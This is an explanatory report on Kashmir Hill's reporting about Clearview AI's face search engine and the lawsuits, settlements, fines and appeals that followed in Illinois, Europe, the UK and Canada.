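# Kashmir Hill's reporting on Clearview AI's lawsuits, fines and settlements

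## What did Kashmir Hill report about Clearview, and why did lawsuits follow?

Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, revealed in January 2020 the existence of Clearview AI, a small company that was selling facial recognition to the police. She has covered privacy since 2009, when she started a blog called The Not-So-Private Parts while studying journalism, and she joined the Times in 2019 after working at Forbes, Gizmodo Media Group and elsewhere. In December 2022, she and Corey Kilgannon reported that the owner of Madison Square Garden was using facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms had sued the company. Her book on Clearview, *Your Face Belongs to Us*, came out in September 2023.

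Clearview, based in New York, sells a search engine for faces. Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer who had made Facebook quizzes and iPhone games, founded it with Richard Schwartz, and the investor Peter Thiel put in the first $200,000. The founders were unsure who would buy the product. Hill told The Verge in October 2023 that they pitched it to hotels, grocery stores and landlords until a security director at a real estate company suggested his old colleagues in the New York Police Department. Police forces and federal agencies became the main customers. Legal action since 2020 has led to a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), fines abroad that Clearview has contested, and a 2024 class settlement whose approval an appeals court vacated in July 2026.

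### How the search works

Clearview gets its pictures by scraping, or copying material from public websites automatically and in bulk. One of its earliest sources was Venmo, a payment app whose home page showed users' transactions as they happened, with profile photographs and links. Ton-That wrote a program that visited the page every few seconds and saved the faces on it. Clearview later scraped Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube and many smaller sites.

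The software then converts each face into a faceprint, a numerical description of its geometry. The *Clearview AI Class Action Complaint* (2020) described the faceprint as a vector, or list of numbers, reflecting features such as the distance between the eyes. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists even if the lighting or angle differs. When an officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software makes a faceprint of it and looks for the closest ones in the database. The officer sees a set of small face images, each with a link to the page it came from. The name usually comes from one of those pages, such as a social media profile or an employer's website.

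Clearview can help identify someone from a face in the background of a stranger's photo. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, a radio interview, Hill described how a Department of Homeland Security officer searched for the man in an image of child abuse. The only useful result was someone else's Instagram photo from a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas, which showed the suspect behind a supplements counter in the background. The officer called the supplements company, and investigators eventually found and arrested the man. But a match shows only that two faces look alike, so it can point to the wrong person. Hill also described a Black man from Georgia who spent a week in jail over purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after police there ran a surveillance still through Clearview and it returned his face.

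Most facial recognition vendors supply only the algorithm, and the customer provides the photographs. Clearview supplies the photographs too. Its legal trouble stems from this, because the company itself collects and keeps the faceprints of people who have never dealt with it. Its database has grown throughout the litigation, from about 3 billion images when Hill first wrote about the company to 30 billion by 2023. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's article in the Czech outlet Lupa.cz, put it at 60 billion in 2026. These are totals of images, not people, and a search for Hill returned about 160. Clearview may also be expanding what its product does. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) described a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

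### What the January 2020 article revealed

Hill's reporting began with a tip in the autumn of 2019 from a researcher who had requested public records about police use of facial recognition. The Atlanta Police Department had sent him a 26-page file on Clearview, a company he did not know. The file included a confidential legal memo by Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, written to reassure police forces that they could use Clearview without breaking the law. So the company had anticipated legal questions, at least about its customers' use of the product.

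Hill had trouble finding Clearview. Its website gave an office address a few blocks from the Times, but when she walked there, she found no such building. Its one employee on LinkedIn appeared to be invented. Police officers were willing to talk, and several offered to run Hill's photograph to show her how the app performed, but then they stopped replying. Clearview had set an alert for her face, and each time an officer uploaded her picture, the company told the officer not to speak to her. For a while, it also blocked her face from returning any results. Hill concluded that Clearview could see whom the police were searching for and could decide whether a given person could be found.

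The Times published Hill's article "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It" on 18 January 2020. According to The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"*, an interview with Hill, the article made public the company's existence, who founded it, what its app could do and that police were buying it. The article reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the app and that Clearview had collected 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Venmo, according to IAPP's later summary in *ACLU files class action vs. Clearview AI under biometric privacy law*. The same month, BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had promoted itself to police departments by citing a New York case in which the New York police said it had played no part.

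Four days after the article, on 22 January, an Illinois resident named David Mutnick filed the first federal case, in Chicago. *Mutnick v. Clearview AI* (2020) was a class action, a suit that one person brings on behalf of everybody in the same position, and it named Ton-That and Schwartz as defendants alongside the company. A second Illinois complaint, *Hall v. Clearview AI* (2020), followed in February and referred to the Times article in its first sentence. A class action was filed in Virginia the same month, Vermont's attorney general sued in March, and the ACLU brought its own case in Illinois later in the year. The suits followed the article so quickly because people cannot sue over a database they have never heard of, and Clearview had told nobody that they were in it. Mutnick's lawyers drew much of their account of the company from what they called publicly available information,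 most of which had been public for less than a week.

### The Illinois law

Mutnick argued on behalf of Americans across the country that Clearview had violated the Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Because the Constitution mostly restrains governments, his lawyers had to argue that a private company had acted as an agent of the police. He also made a claim on behalf of Illinois residents under a state statute, which did not require that argument.

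The statute is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of "hand or face geometry", but excludes photographs. Copying somebody's picture from Facebook therefore does not in itself violate the act. The act is relevant because Clearview makes a faceprint from the picture.

The act requires a private entity to tell people in writing that it is collecting their faceprints, for what purpose and for how long, and to obtain a written release before it does so. An employer with a fingerprint clock can meet these requirements with a form, but Clearview could hardly meet them, because it makes faceprints of people with whom it has had no dealings. A separate clause forbids any private entity to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data and, unlike the disclosure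 clause, has no exception for people who consent. Private entities must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

Any person "aggrieved by a violation" can sue without relying on a regulator. A plaintiff who wins recovers $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. The fixed sums matter because the harm of being in a database without knowing it is real but very hard to price. The court can also award legal fees and issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

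The act exempts state and local government agencies, as well as their contractors "when working for that State agency or local unit of government". Clearview had an obvious reason to rely on the contractor exemption, since its customers included the police in Springfield, Illinois, but the exemption's scope is unclear. It does not mention federal agencies, and it is hard to see how it could cover sales to private companies, or scraping that Clearview did before any Illinois agency had signed up. The act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which has its own privacy rules. Mutnick alleged that banks had been given access to Clearview's database. This exemption would protect any such bank, but not Clearview.

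In August 2024 Illinois reduced what plaintiffs can recover. The state's Supreme Court had held in Cothron v. White Castle, a case about employees' fingerprints, that every scan was a new violation. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once for it. Repeated disclosures to the same recipient also count once. At the higher rate, a person with 160 photographs in Clearview's database could have claimed $800,000 if each faceprint counted separately, compared with $5,000 for the collection now. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), a federal appeals court decided on 1 April 2026 that the amendment also governs cases that were already pending when the legislature passed it. The consolidated suits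 against Clearview date from 2020, so the lower ceiling should apply to them.

Even if each person could recover damages only once, the total would be dangerous for a small company. Hill told The Verge that Clearview had raised something like $30 million. Paying $5,000 each to 6,000 Illinois residents would use up all of it.

Plaintiffs had few other legal options. "We don't have anything at the federal level that addresses what Clearview has done," Hill said at a talk reported in Harvard University's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). The websites that Clearview had scraped could have sued, but as far as Hill could establish, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Venmo only sent letters demanding that it stop. She never got a satisfactory explanation, but suspected that the companies doubted they would win because a court had sided with hiQ, a startup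 that scraped LinkedIn, in an earlier dispute. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia let residents request their data and have it deleted, which helps people who know about the database but does not require Clearview to get their consent first. Illinois had a law that covered what Clearview did, set fixed damages for violations and let ordinary people sue, and much of the litigation was consolidated there.

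### What Hill thinks the law can do

"I'm not a policymaker. I am a journalist," Hill told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. But in the same interview she called "laws work" one of the themes of her book, and she has repeated the point often enough for it to count as a position. Clearview's later history provides a test of that position.

Hill's favourite evidence comes from the company that owns Madison Square Garden, which used facial recognition to keep opposing lawyers out of its New York venues. When she took a banned lawyer to a hockey game, guards stopped them within about a minute. The company does not do this at its Chicago theatre, because BIPA would require the lawyers' consent. This is a good natural comparison because the same owner and technology are subject to different rules. However, it involves a business that needs to operate openly in Illinois,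 while Clearview can scrape an Illinois resident's photographs from anywhere.

Hill is much less sure about laws that leave it to individuals to opt out. California requires companies to publish the number of deletion requests they receive, and Hill found in Clearview's figures that fewer than a thousand Californians had requested deletion in two years. She thinks people rarely foresee the harm before it happens to them. Hill could not make a request because New York gave her no such right.

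In an interview named after her book, *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023), Hill said that privacy authorities in Europe, Canada and Australia had found Clearview's conduct illegal, and that they had "effectively pushed Clearview AI entirely out of Europe" as a place to do business. But they had not managed to get their citizens out of the database, and Clearview had paid none of the fines. The company was still disputing its fine from the British regulator in October 2026, when *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported its latest arguments.

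Hill does not expect a complete ban, because she has met too many police officers who value the tool, and she told The Verge that Congress is too gridlocked to give her much hope. She often cites wiretapping as a precedent. In the 1960s, Americans worried that tiny microphones would end private conversation, and legislators responded by restricting secret recording. She argues that this is why most surveillance cameras today don't record sound. She told an audience at the University of Virginia's law school that the country could make the same kind of choice about faces. The Illinois law, BIPA, is weaker than wiretap law in one respect, because it lets state and local police search as many faces as they like, while police generally need a court order to listen in on conversations.

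## What did the 2022 ACLU settlement stop, and what did it allow?

The ACLU sued Clearview in Illinois state court in Chicago on 28 May 2020, four months after Hill revealed the company's existence. Its Illinois branch and four local groups joined the suit: the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, the Sex Workers Outreach Project Chicago, the Illinois Public Interest Research Group and Mujeres Latinas en Acción, which works with survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault, many of them undocumented immigrants. They sued on behalf of members and clients who had posted photos of themselves online and had particular reasons to fear a face search engine. A violent former partner, for instance, could use one to find someone who had moved away.

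The plaintiffs sought an injunction, not damages. According to the ACLU's page on the case, they asked the court to make Clearview delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and stop making new ones unless it followed BIPA's consent procedure.

Clearview replied in an October 2020 brief, *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, that there was nothing left to forbid. It said that before the ACLU sued, it had cancelled its contracts with private companies everywhere and with all customers in Illinois, including the police. It said it had also stopped making faceprints from photographs that it could link to Illinois. But these changes were voluntary, and Clearview could have reversed them.

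### Is a faceprint speech?

Clearview's most ambitious argument was that the First Amendment protected its business. Hill reported for the Times in August 2020, in *Facial Recognition Start-Up Mounts a First Amendment Defense in Privacy Suits*, that the company had hired Floyd Abrams, who had represented the newspaper in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. Abrams was 84 and had not seen the app working, partly because he did not own a smartphone. He told Hill that although the technology was new, the cases were about a company's right to create and disseminate information, and that privacy had to give way where it directly conflicted with that right. He cited Sorrell v. IMS Health, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Vermont could not stop pharmacies from selling information about what doctors prescribed. He thought the questions in Clearview's cases might reach the Supreme Court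 too.

Clearview's lawyers argued in the October brief that collecting and publishing information is speech, and that a search engine exercises a kind of editorial judgement when it selects results. They said that every photograph in the database was already public and that Clearview could lawfully hire a vast team of people to compare the photographs by eye, so BIPA in effect penalised it for doing the same thing efficiently. They argued that this made BIPA a restriction on the content of speech, which a court must strike down unless the state has a compelling reason for it and has drawn it narrowly. They said Illinois had no such reason because people who post their pictures have given up any privacy in them. That last claim is weak for anyone who appears in somebody else's picture, like the man behind the supplements counter in Las Vegas.

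In the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2020), the plaintiffs accepted that Clearview could gather public photographs and run a search engine, but objected to the step in between, measuring people's faces. They argued that publishing a picture of someone's hands is different from taking their fingerprints, and that if making a faceprint were speech, building a DNA profile from skin cells shed in public would be too. They also argued that BIPA could not be aimed at a message, because a company that made faceprints would violate it even if it never showed them to anyone. They asked the court to use the more lenient test from United States v. O'Brien, a 1968 case about destroying draft cards. Under that test, a state may regulate conduct in a way that also burdens speech if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more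 than necessary.

Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case on 27 August 2021. She did not fully accept the ACLU's distinction between conduct and speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had filed a brief on the ACLU's side, quoted her as holding that faceprinting "involves expression and its predicates" and deserves some First Amendment protection. But she applied the more lenient test, because BIPA does not favour any viewpoint, and found that BIPA met it. People cannot replace their faces once somebody has misused the data, and requiring consent gives them back control. She answered the complaint that BIPA would damage Clearview's business model by saying that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without regard to whether this was legal in every state.

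She also rejected Clearview's other defences. Law Street Media's *Judge: Clearview AI Cannot Use First Amendment as Defense in ACLU's Privacy Suit* reported that she had jurisdiction over the New York company because it had marketed and sold its service in Illinois. Clearview had also argued that BIPA does not cover faceprints made from photographs, since the act excludes photographs themselves, but its lawyers chose not to press this at the hearing.

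The commentary *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, questioned whether the free speech ruling would survive an appeal. Its more serious objection was that a law protecting Illinois residents may deter Clearview from collecting pictures of anyone, because the company cannot tell from a face whether somebody lives in Illinois. The judge had compared this with child pornography law, which requires publishers to work out which images are illegal. The commentary replied that a face gives some indication of a person's age but not of their home state.

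A federal judge, Sharon Johnson Coleman, also rejected the First Amendment defence in the consolidated class actions in February 2022, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action for Alleged Violations* (2022). Both judges decided only that the suits could proceed, not that Clearview had broken the law. The ACLU settled three months after Coleman's ruling, and no appeals court ruled on the defence in its case.

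### What the parties signed

The two sides filed their agreement on 9 May 2022, and Judge Meyerson signed the consent order two days later. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* and the proposed order attached to it regulate who can use Clearview's faceprint database, whether they pay or not. The rules differ by customer, and some change on 11 May 2027, when the five-year restrictions on Illinois end.

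| Customer | Access until 11 May 2027 | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals outside Illinois | No, unless a BIPA exemption applies or Clearview meets BIPA's consent rules | Same |
| Private companies in Illinois | No, even if an exemption applies | Same rule as outside Illinois |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including police | No | Yes |
| State and local agencies elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
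| Federal agencies, including their Illinois offices | Yes | Yes |

The nationwide bar on private customers has no end date, but it would lapse if a change in the law allowed such sales. Clearview admitted no liability and agreed to pay $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, in four instalments over a year.

Ryan Mac and Hill (2022), reporting for the Times on the day the parties filed the settlement, stressed how much business Clearview could keep. It could still sell to government agencies and possibly to banks, and it could sell its algorithm to companies that supplied their own photographs. The signed documents broadly support this account. The settlement's ban covers the faceprint database, so it does not apply to a firm that buys only the algorithm.

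The agreement allows Clearview to sell to federal agencies, "even those in Illinois", although Mac and Hill wrote that the company could not sell to any entity based in the state, public or private, for five years. An immigration officer in Chicago may therefore use the database, but a Chicago police detective may not.

Mac and Hill also reported that Clearview would adopt a more formal process for trial accounts, to ensure that police officers had their employers' permission. The ACLU's summary was similar. But neither the agreement nor the proposed order mentions trial accounts or an employer's permission. They bar access for any government employee "who is not acting in their official capacity". That should prevent Clearview from giving an officer an account for private use, but it may not cover an officer who tries the app on a real case without telling a superior.

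Clearview's right to sell to banks is also less certain than the article suggested. The order does not name banks. It permits access consistent with BIPA's exemptions, but the exemption for financial institutions does not clearly extend to their suppliers. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Mac and Hill that the company did "not have plans" to offer the database to anyone except government agencies.

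The article left out what happened to the plaintiffs' main demand, deletion. Clearview agreed to delete every faceprint it had made before it stopped serving private customers, once other lawsuits no longer required it to keep them. But it could make them again from the same photographs, so the deletion clause didn't take anybody out of the search engine. The plaintiffs acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" the faceprints, and accepted that this would not be a breach.

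The plaintiffs also promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices, as long as it complies with the settlement. If Illinois police start using the database again after May 2027, the ACLU cannot challenge this unless the law changes and the court then releases it from its promise. The promise binds only the six plaintiffs, so the federal class actions continued.

### Who won?

The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* presented the bar on private sales as the settlement's main achievement. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said that Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit". Clearview's side described an agreement that changed little. Abrams told Mac and Hill that the company had agreed "to continue to not provide its services" to the Illinois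 police for a period of time. The word "continue" matched the company's own account that it had left both the private market and Illinois two years earlier.

The settlement nevertheless lets the ACLU take Clearview to court if the company returns to the private market, a power that Clearview's voluntary changes had not provided. The ban also covers the whole country, which the plaintiffs might not have won at trial, because their own brief had argued that BIPA does not regulate the capture of faceprints in other states.

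In return, the plaintiffs let Clearview keep selling to government agencies. BIPA's contractor exemption gave them little legal basis to challenge sales to state and local police. But the exemption does not mention federal agencies, and by settling, the plaintiffs gave up the chance to argue at trial that Clearview's federal work was unlawful without consent.

### Sales to federal agencies since 2022

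Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has since become a much larger customer. It paid Clearview $224,000 for licences in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. On 5 September 2025 it signed a new contract without inviting competing bids. ICE committed $3.75 million at the start, nearly 17 times the 2020 payment. USAspending (2025), the government's public spending database, lists the $9.2 million value given in press reports as the maximum if ICE takes up options running to September 2027. G2Xchange, a commercial tracker of federal contracts, attributes about 87% of Clearview's federal contracting to ICE.

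The official description of the 2025 contract gives two purposes: identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, and investigating assaults on law enforcement officers. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* (2025) quoted broader contract language about supporting "a broad range of investigations", including finding and arresting suspects. The settlement made it harder for a private individual to search for the undocumented clients of Mujeres Latinas en Acción, but it did not stop ICE from doing so.

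Other agencies have bought much less. FPDS's *List of contracts matching your search criteria* (2026), a federal procurement database printout, shows that the Marshals Service committed $95,000 between February 2024 and April 2025. The Marshals Service placed another order, for $78,800, in March 2026 to help catch fugitives, according to Federal Compass (2026). The Army renewed a contract for its special operations forces in 2026, and Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations* reported that the Army's justification referred to identifying "high-value targets". Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

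Customs and Border Protection first placed two Clearview orders worth $45,000 in June 2025, for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma. In February 2026 it drew up a contract for 15 licences totalling $225,000, mainly for intelligence work at its National Targeting Center. FedScoop reported that the work was due to begin in September. The contract requires Clearview to report each month who logged in and how many searches they ran. It also anticipates a privacy review, but Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* found no published assessment specific to Clearview. The settlement doesn't limit how federal officers use the database, so any limits have to come from rules like these.

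All of these sales are consistent with the settlement. They support Clearview's view that it kept the market it cared about, but they cannot show whether it has obeyed the ban on private customers.

### Opting out

Illinois residents have some protection from federal searches. Until May 2027, Clearview must filter out photographs whose location data links them to Illinois, which it was already doing before the settlement. The filter misses a lot because, as the ACLU noted in its complaint, many online photographs of Illinois residents carry no location data.

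The opt-out form goes further and has no fixed end date. Illinois residents can upload a photograph, which Clearview uses to block search results showing them and to avoid collecting new pictures of them, as far as it can. The ACLU confirmed that the block applies to searches by law enforcement, but an undocumented immigrant who wants to be hidden from ICE has to send a photograph to Clearview, which supplies ICE. Clearview may use the uploaded photographs only to run the programme or to meet its obligations in litigation. It also agreed to spend $50,000 on online advertisements for the form.

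The settlement gives only Illinois residents a right to opt out. Residents of California and three other states get their deletion rights from their own states' privacy laws.

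## Why have fines and orders abroad not stopped Clearview?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground before it handles anyone's data, rather than leaving people to opt out of a database like Clearview's. National regulators can fine a company that has no such ground, and those in four EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. The United Kingdom has also fined Clearview under its own version of the law, the UK GDPR, and Clearview is contesting that fine.

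Later evidence supports Hill's view that the authorities had closed the European market to Clearview but achieved little else. It also suggests that closing the market made their fines harder to collect, because a company with no business in Europe has nothing there for them to seize.

### What the regulators decided

Most of the European cases began on 27 May 2021, when campaign groups filed coordinated complaints in five countries. Privacy International, a privacy charity, filed in the UK and France, and allied groups filed in Italy, Greece and Austria. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists what each regulator decided. The Dutch regulator followed with its own decision in September 2024. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, traced what happened to the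 fines.

| Country | Date | Fine | Order | Paid or obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 16 December 2021 | None | Stop, and delete data within two months | Not obeyed |
| France | 20 October 2022 | €20 million, for ignoring the 2021 order | – | Not paid |
| France | 10 May 2023 | €5.2 million, for still ignoring it | – | Not paid |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete and stop | Not paid |
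| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Delete and stop | Not paid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Delete and stop | Not paid |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | No general ban | – |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete and stop | Under appeal |
| Canada (British Columbia) | December 2021 | None | Stop offering the service; try to stop collecting and to delete | Clearview has asked to appeal |

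The EU fines total more than three times what Hill thought Clearview had raised from investors. Solomon found in April 2025 that the company had paid none of them. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, written after a British ruling that October, still described Clearview as rejecting, ignoring or evading its fines, and listed Australia among the countries that had reprimanded the company.

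Solomon counted Austria among the countries that ordered deletion, but Privacy International recorded no general ban in the Austrian decision. Both could be right if the order covered only the person who had complained.

It is harder to establish whether Clearview has deleted any European data, because outsiders cannot inspect the database. Solomon concluded that it apparently had not. Clearview did not answer when the newsroom asked what it held on one of the newsroom's reporters in the EU. In a separate case, Clearview told the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, although it maintains that European regulators have no authority over it.

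### Why they found the database illegal

The GDPR treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data and puts faceprints in a more sensitive category. Clearview therefore needs a lawful ground to collect photographs, and must also meet one of a few stricter conditions to make faceprints from them.

The campaigners argued that Clearview could do neither. It had not asked for consent. The law also lets companies rely on their "legitimate interests", but the campaigners argued that these could not justify mass collection of faces. One of the stricter conditions covers sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", which resembles Clearview's argument in Illinois that people who post their pictures give up their privacy. The campaigners argued that Clearview did not meet this condition either, and the ACLU's distinction between publishing a picture and measuring the face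 in it also applies here. They added that Clearview had not told people what it was doing, and was using their pictures for a purpose other than the one for which people had posted them.

Regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria concluded that Clearview had no legal basis for processing this data. In Canada, Clearview wanted the exception for "publicly available" information in Alberta's law to cover social media, but a court found the commissioner's narrower reading reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*.

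Regulators also had to show that the GDPR applied to an American company. Article 3(2)(b) extends it to companies outside Europe if their processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Jack Mulcaire, Clearview's chief legal officer, responded to the Dutch fine by saying that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR. Article 3(2)(b) requires neither an office nor customers in the EU, so the remaining dispute is whether Clearview's search engine is related to monitoring behaviour.

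### Why nobody has collected the fines

European regulators can collect fines from Google, Amazon and Meta because those companies have operations in the EU. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets there. The GDPR requires foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, but Clearview never appointed one.

Greece's regulator could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the notice through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, but "no representative showed up to receive it", according to a September 2024 consular document obtained by Solomon. Italy also tried through its New York consulate and got no reply. The state's lawyers then advised the Italian regulator to hire an American law firm. In France, Clearview did not respond to the 2021 order and skipped the hearing on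 its fine.

Greece would have struggled to collect the fine even if it had been delivered. The country's tax authority is normally responsible for collecting such fines, but it told Solomon that it struggles to do so when a company has no economic activity in Greece or the EU, unless a bilateral agreement covers the company. Greece has no such agreement with the United States. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had warned that many countries, including the United States, do not treat another government's administrative penalties as binding.

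The Greek regulator knew Clearview was unlikely to pay when it set the fine. "We don't expect to get the payment," one official told Solomon, calling the approach "name and shame". A fine can still damage a company's reputation, but Clearview's American government customers have kept buying.

Clearview says it cannot tell whose data it has been ordered to delete. Hoan Ton-That, its former chief executive, argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. Citizenship is the wrong test, since the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their nationality, but a photograph doesn't establish residence either, a problem that also arose in Illinois.

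The difficulty is real, but Clearview could still take some measures, such as the location filter and opt-out form it introduced in Illinois. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that a Canadian appeal judge cited Illinois as evidence that the company could do the same for British Columbia. These measures would miss many people but remove some.

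The regulators had more effect on Clearview's sales. The company says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there could apparently reach its tool only through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Clearview also left Canada during an investigation. European and Canadian police are therefore less likely to use Clearview to search for their own citizens, but American officers can still find those people with it.

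### The British test case

Clearview did not take part in the Greek proceedings, but it has fought the British ones through three levels of court. The British case is now the main test of whether this kind of privacy law applies to the company. In November 2021, the regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it might fine Clearview just over £17 million. The following May, it fined the company about £7.5 million.

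Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions, and won on 17 October 2023. *Clearview AI*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the tribunal found that Clearview's clients were monitoring people's behaviour and that Clearview's own processing was related to this. That put the company within the law's territorial scope, meaning the companies it reaches. But the clients were foreign governments, whose national security and policing work lies outside European law, so the tribunal held that Clearview's processing fell outside the law's material scope, meaning the activities it covers.

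The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where Privacy International supported it. Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025) describes Clearview's argument that regulating the company would amount to indirectly regulating foreign states. Clearview also said that its work had effectively merged with its clients' work. The three judges disagreed because they thought the two were no more merged than the parties to any other deal that involves sending electronic data.

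According to the Upper Tribunal's official summary of its ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the exclusion Clearview had relied on covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, and a private company does not come within it by selling to a foreign police force. The judges also rejected the ICO's broader reading of the exclusion. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal* adds that foreign states remain outside the GDPR, but that the lower tribunal had too little evidence to conclude the same about all of Clearview's private customers.

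The ruling of 6 October 2025 also went further than the first tribunal on monitoring. Clearview had argued that it only gathered pictures automatically and did not watch anybody. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring can consist of collecting, sorting and storing data by machine so that somebody can later use it to profile a person. What matters is that "the data is available to be accessed should access be needed". Clearview keeps adding pictures of the same people, with links to where they appeared, so a customer can work out what someone has been doing and with whom, even though the software does not follow anyone around.

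The ICO won on three of its four grounds, but RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the judges decided only that the ICO had the power to act. They sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine should stand. Biometric Update nevertheless headlined its report *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

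Before that could happen, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out Clearview's three grounds of appeal as described in the written argument of Privacy International, an opponent of Clearview in the case.

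1. **Does Clearview itself monitor behaviour?** Clearview says it does not. The regulator, now called the Information Commission, and Privacy International say it does. If the court agrees with them, Clearview loses the whole appeal, because it does not claim an exemption for its own activities.
2. **If not, is its processing related to monitoring by its clients?** Clearview disputes this, although both tribunals found that the law covers such a link. The regulator and Privacy International defend the finding. If Clearview wins on this ground as well as the first, it is outside the law's territorial scope.
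3. **If it is related, does Clearview escape because those clients are foreign states?** Clearview says that processing for such clients falls outside the UK GDPR. Privacy International replies that only governments can claim that kind of protection, and that a private contractor cannot borrow it.

No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, it can still defend its conduct before the First-tier Tribunal. If it loses there too, the ICO will have the same trouble collecting the money as the Greek and Italian regulators.

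Clearview nevertheless seems worried about the order to delete data. Burt reported that the company argued deletion could end its business. That is hard to reconcile with its conduct in France, where it ignored a similar order and continued as before.

### Canada's order and its limits

Clearview operated in Canada from 2019 to July 2020, and its clients there included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec investigated together and found that it had broken federal and provincial law. Energeticcity.ca's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026) recounts that Clearview withdrew during the investigation.

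British Columbia's commissioner then issued an order that covered more than sales. It required Clearview to make its best efforts to stop collecting the faces of people in the province without consent, and to delete those it already had. Requiring best efforts rather than a perfect result partly answers Clearview's objection that it cannot identify everyone.

Clearview challenged British Columbia's privacy order and lost in the province's Supreme Court in December 2024, then again in its Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. According to Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026), the appeal judges held that provincial law can apply to a foreign company whose online activities have a "real and substantial connection" to the province. This test is looser than the GDPR's because it doesn't require proof that Clearview monitors behaviour.

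In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision on that request as of 4 June.

### Other ways to reach the company

Some regulators have turned to people and organisations they can reach more easily than Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview. This protects Dutch people from searches by those organisations, but it gives Clearview little reason to change what it does elsewhere. The regulator also told Solomon that it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and it urged lawmakers to consider criminal penalties. France's regulator reportedly asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help, but the commission would have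 to be willing to give it.

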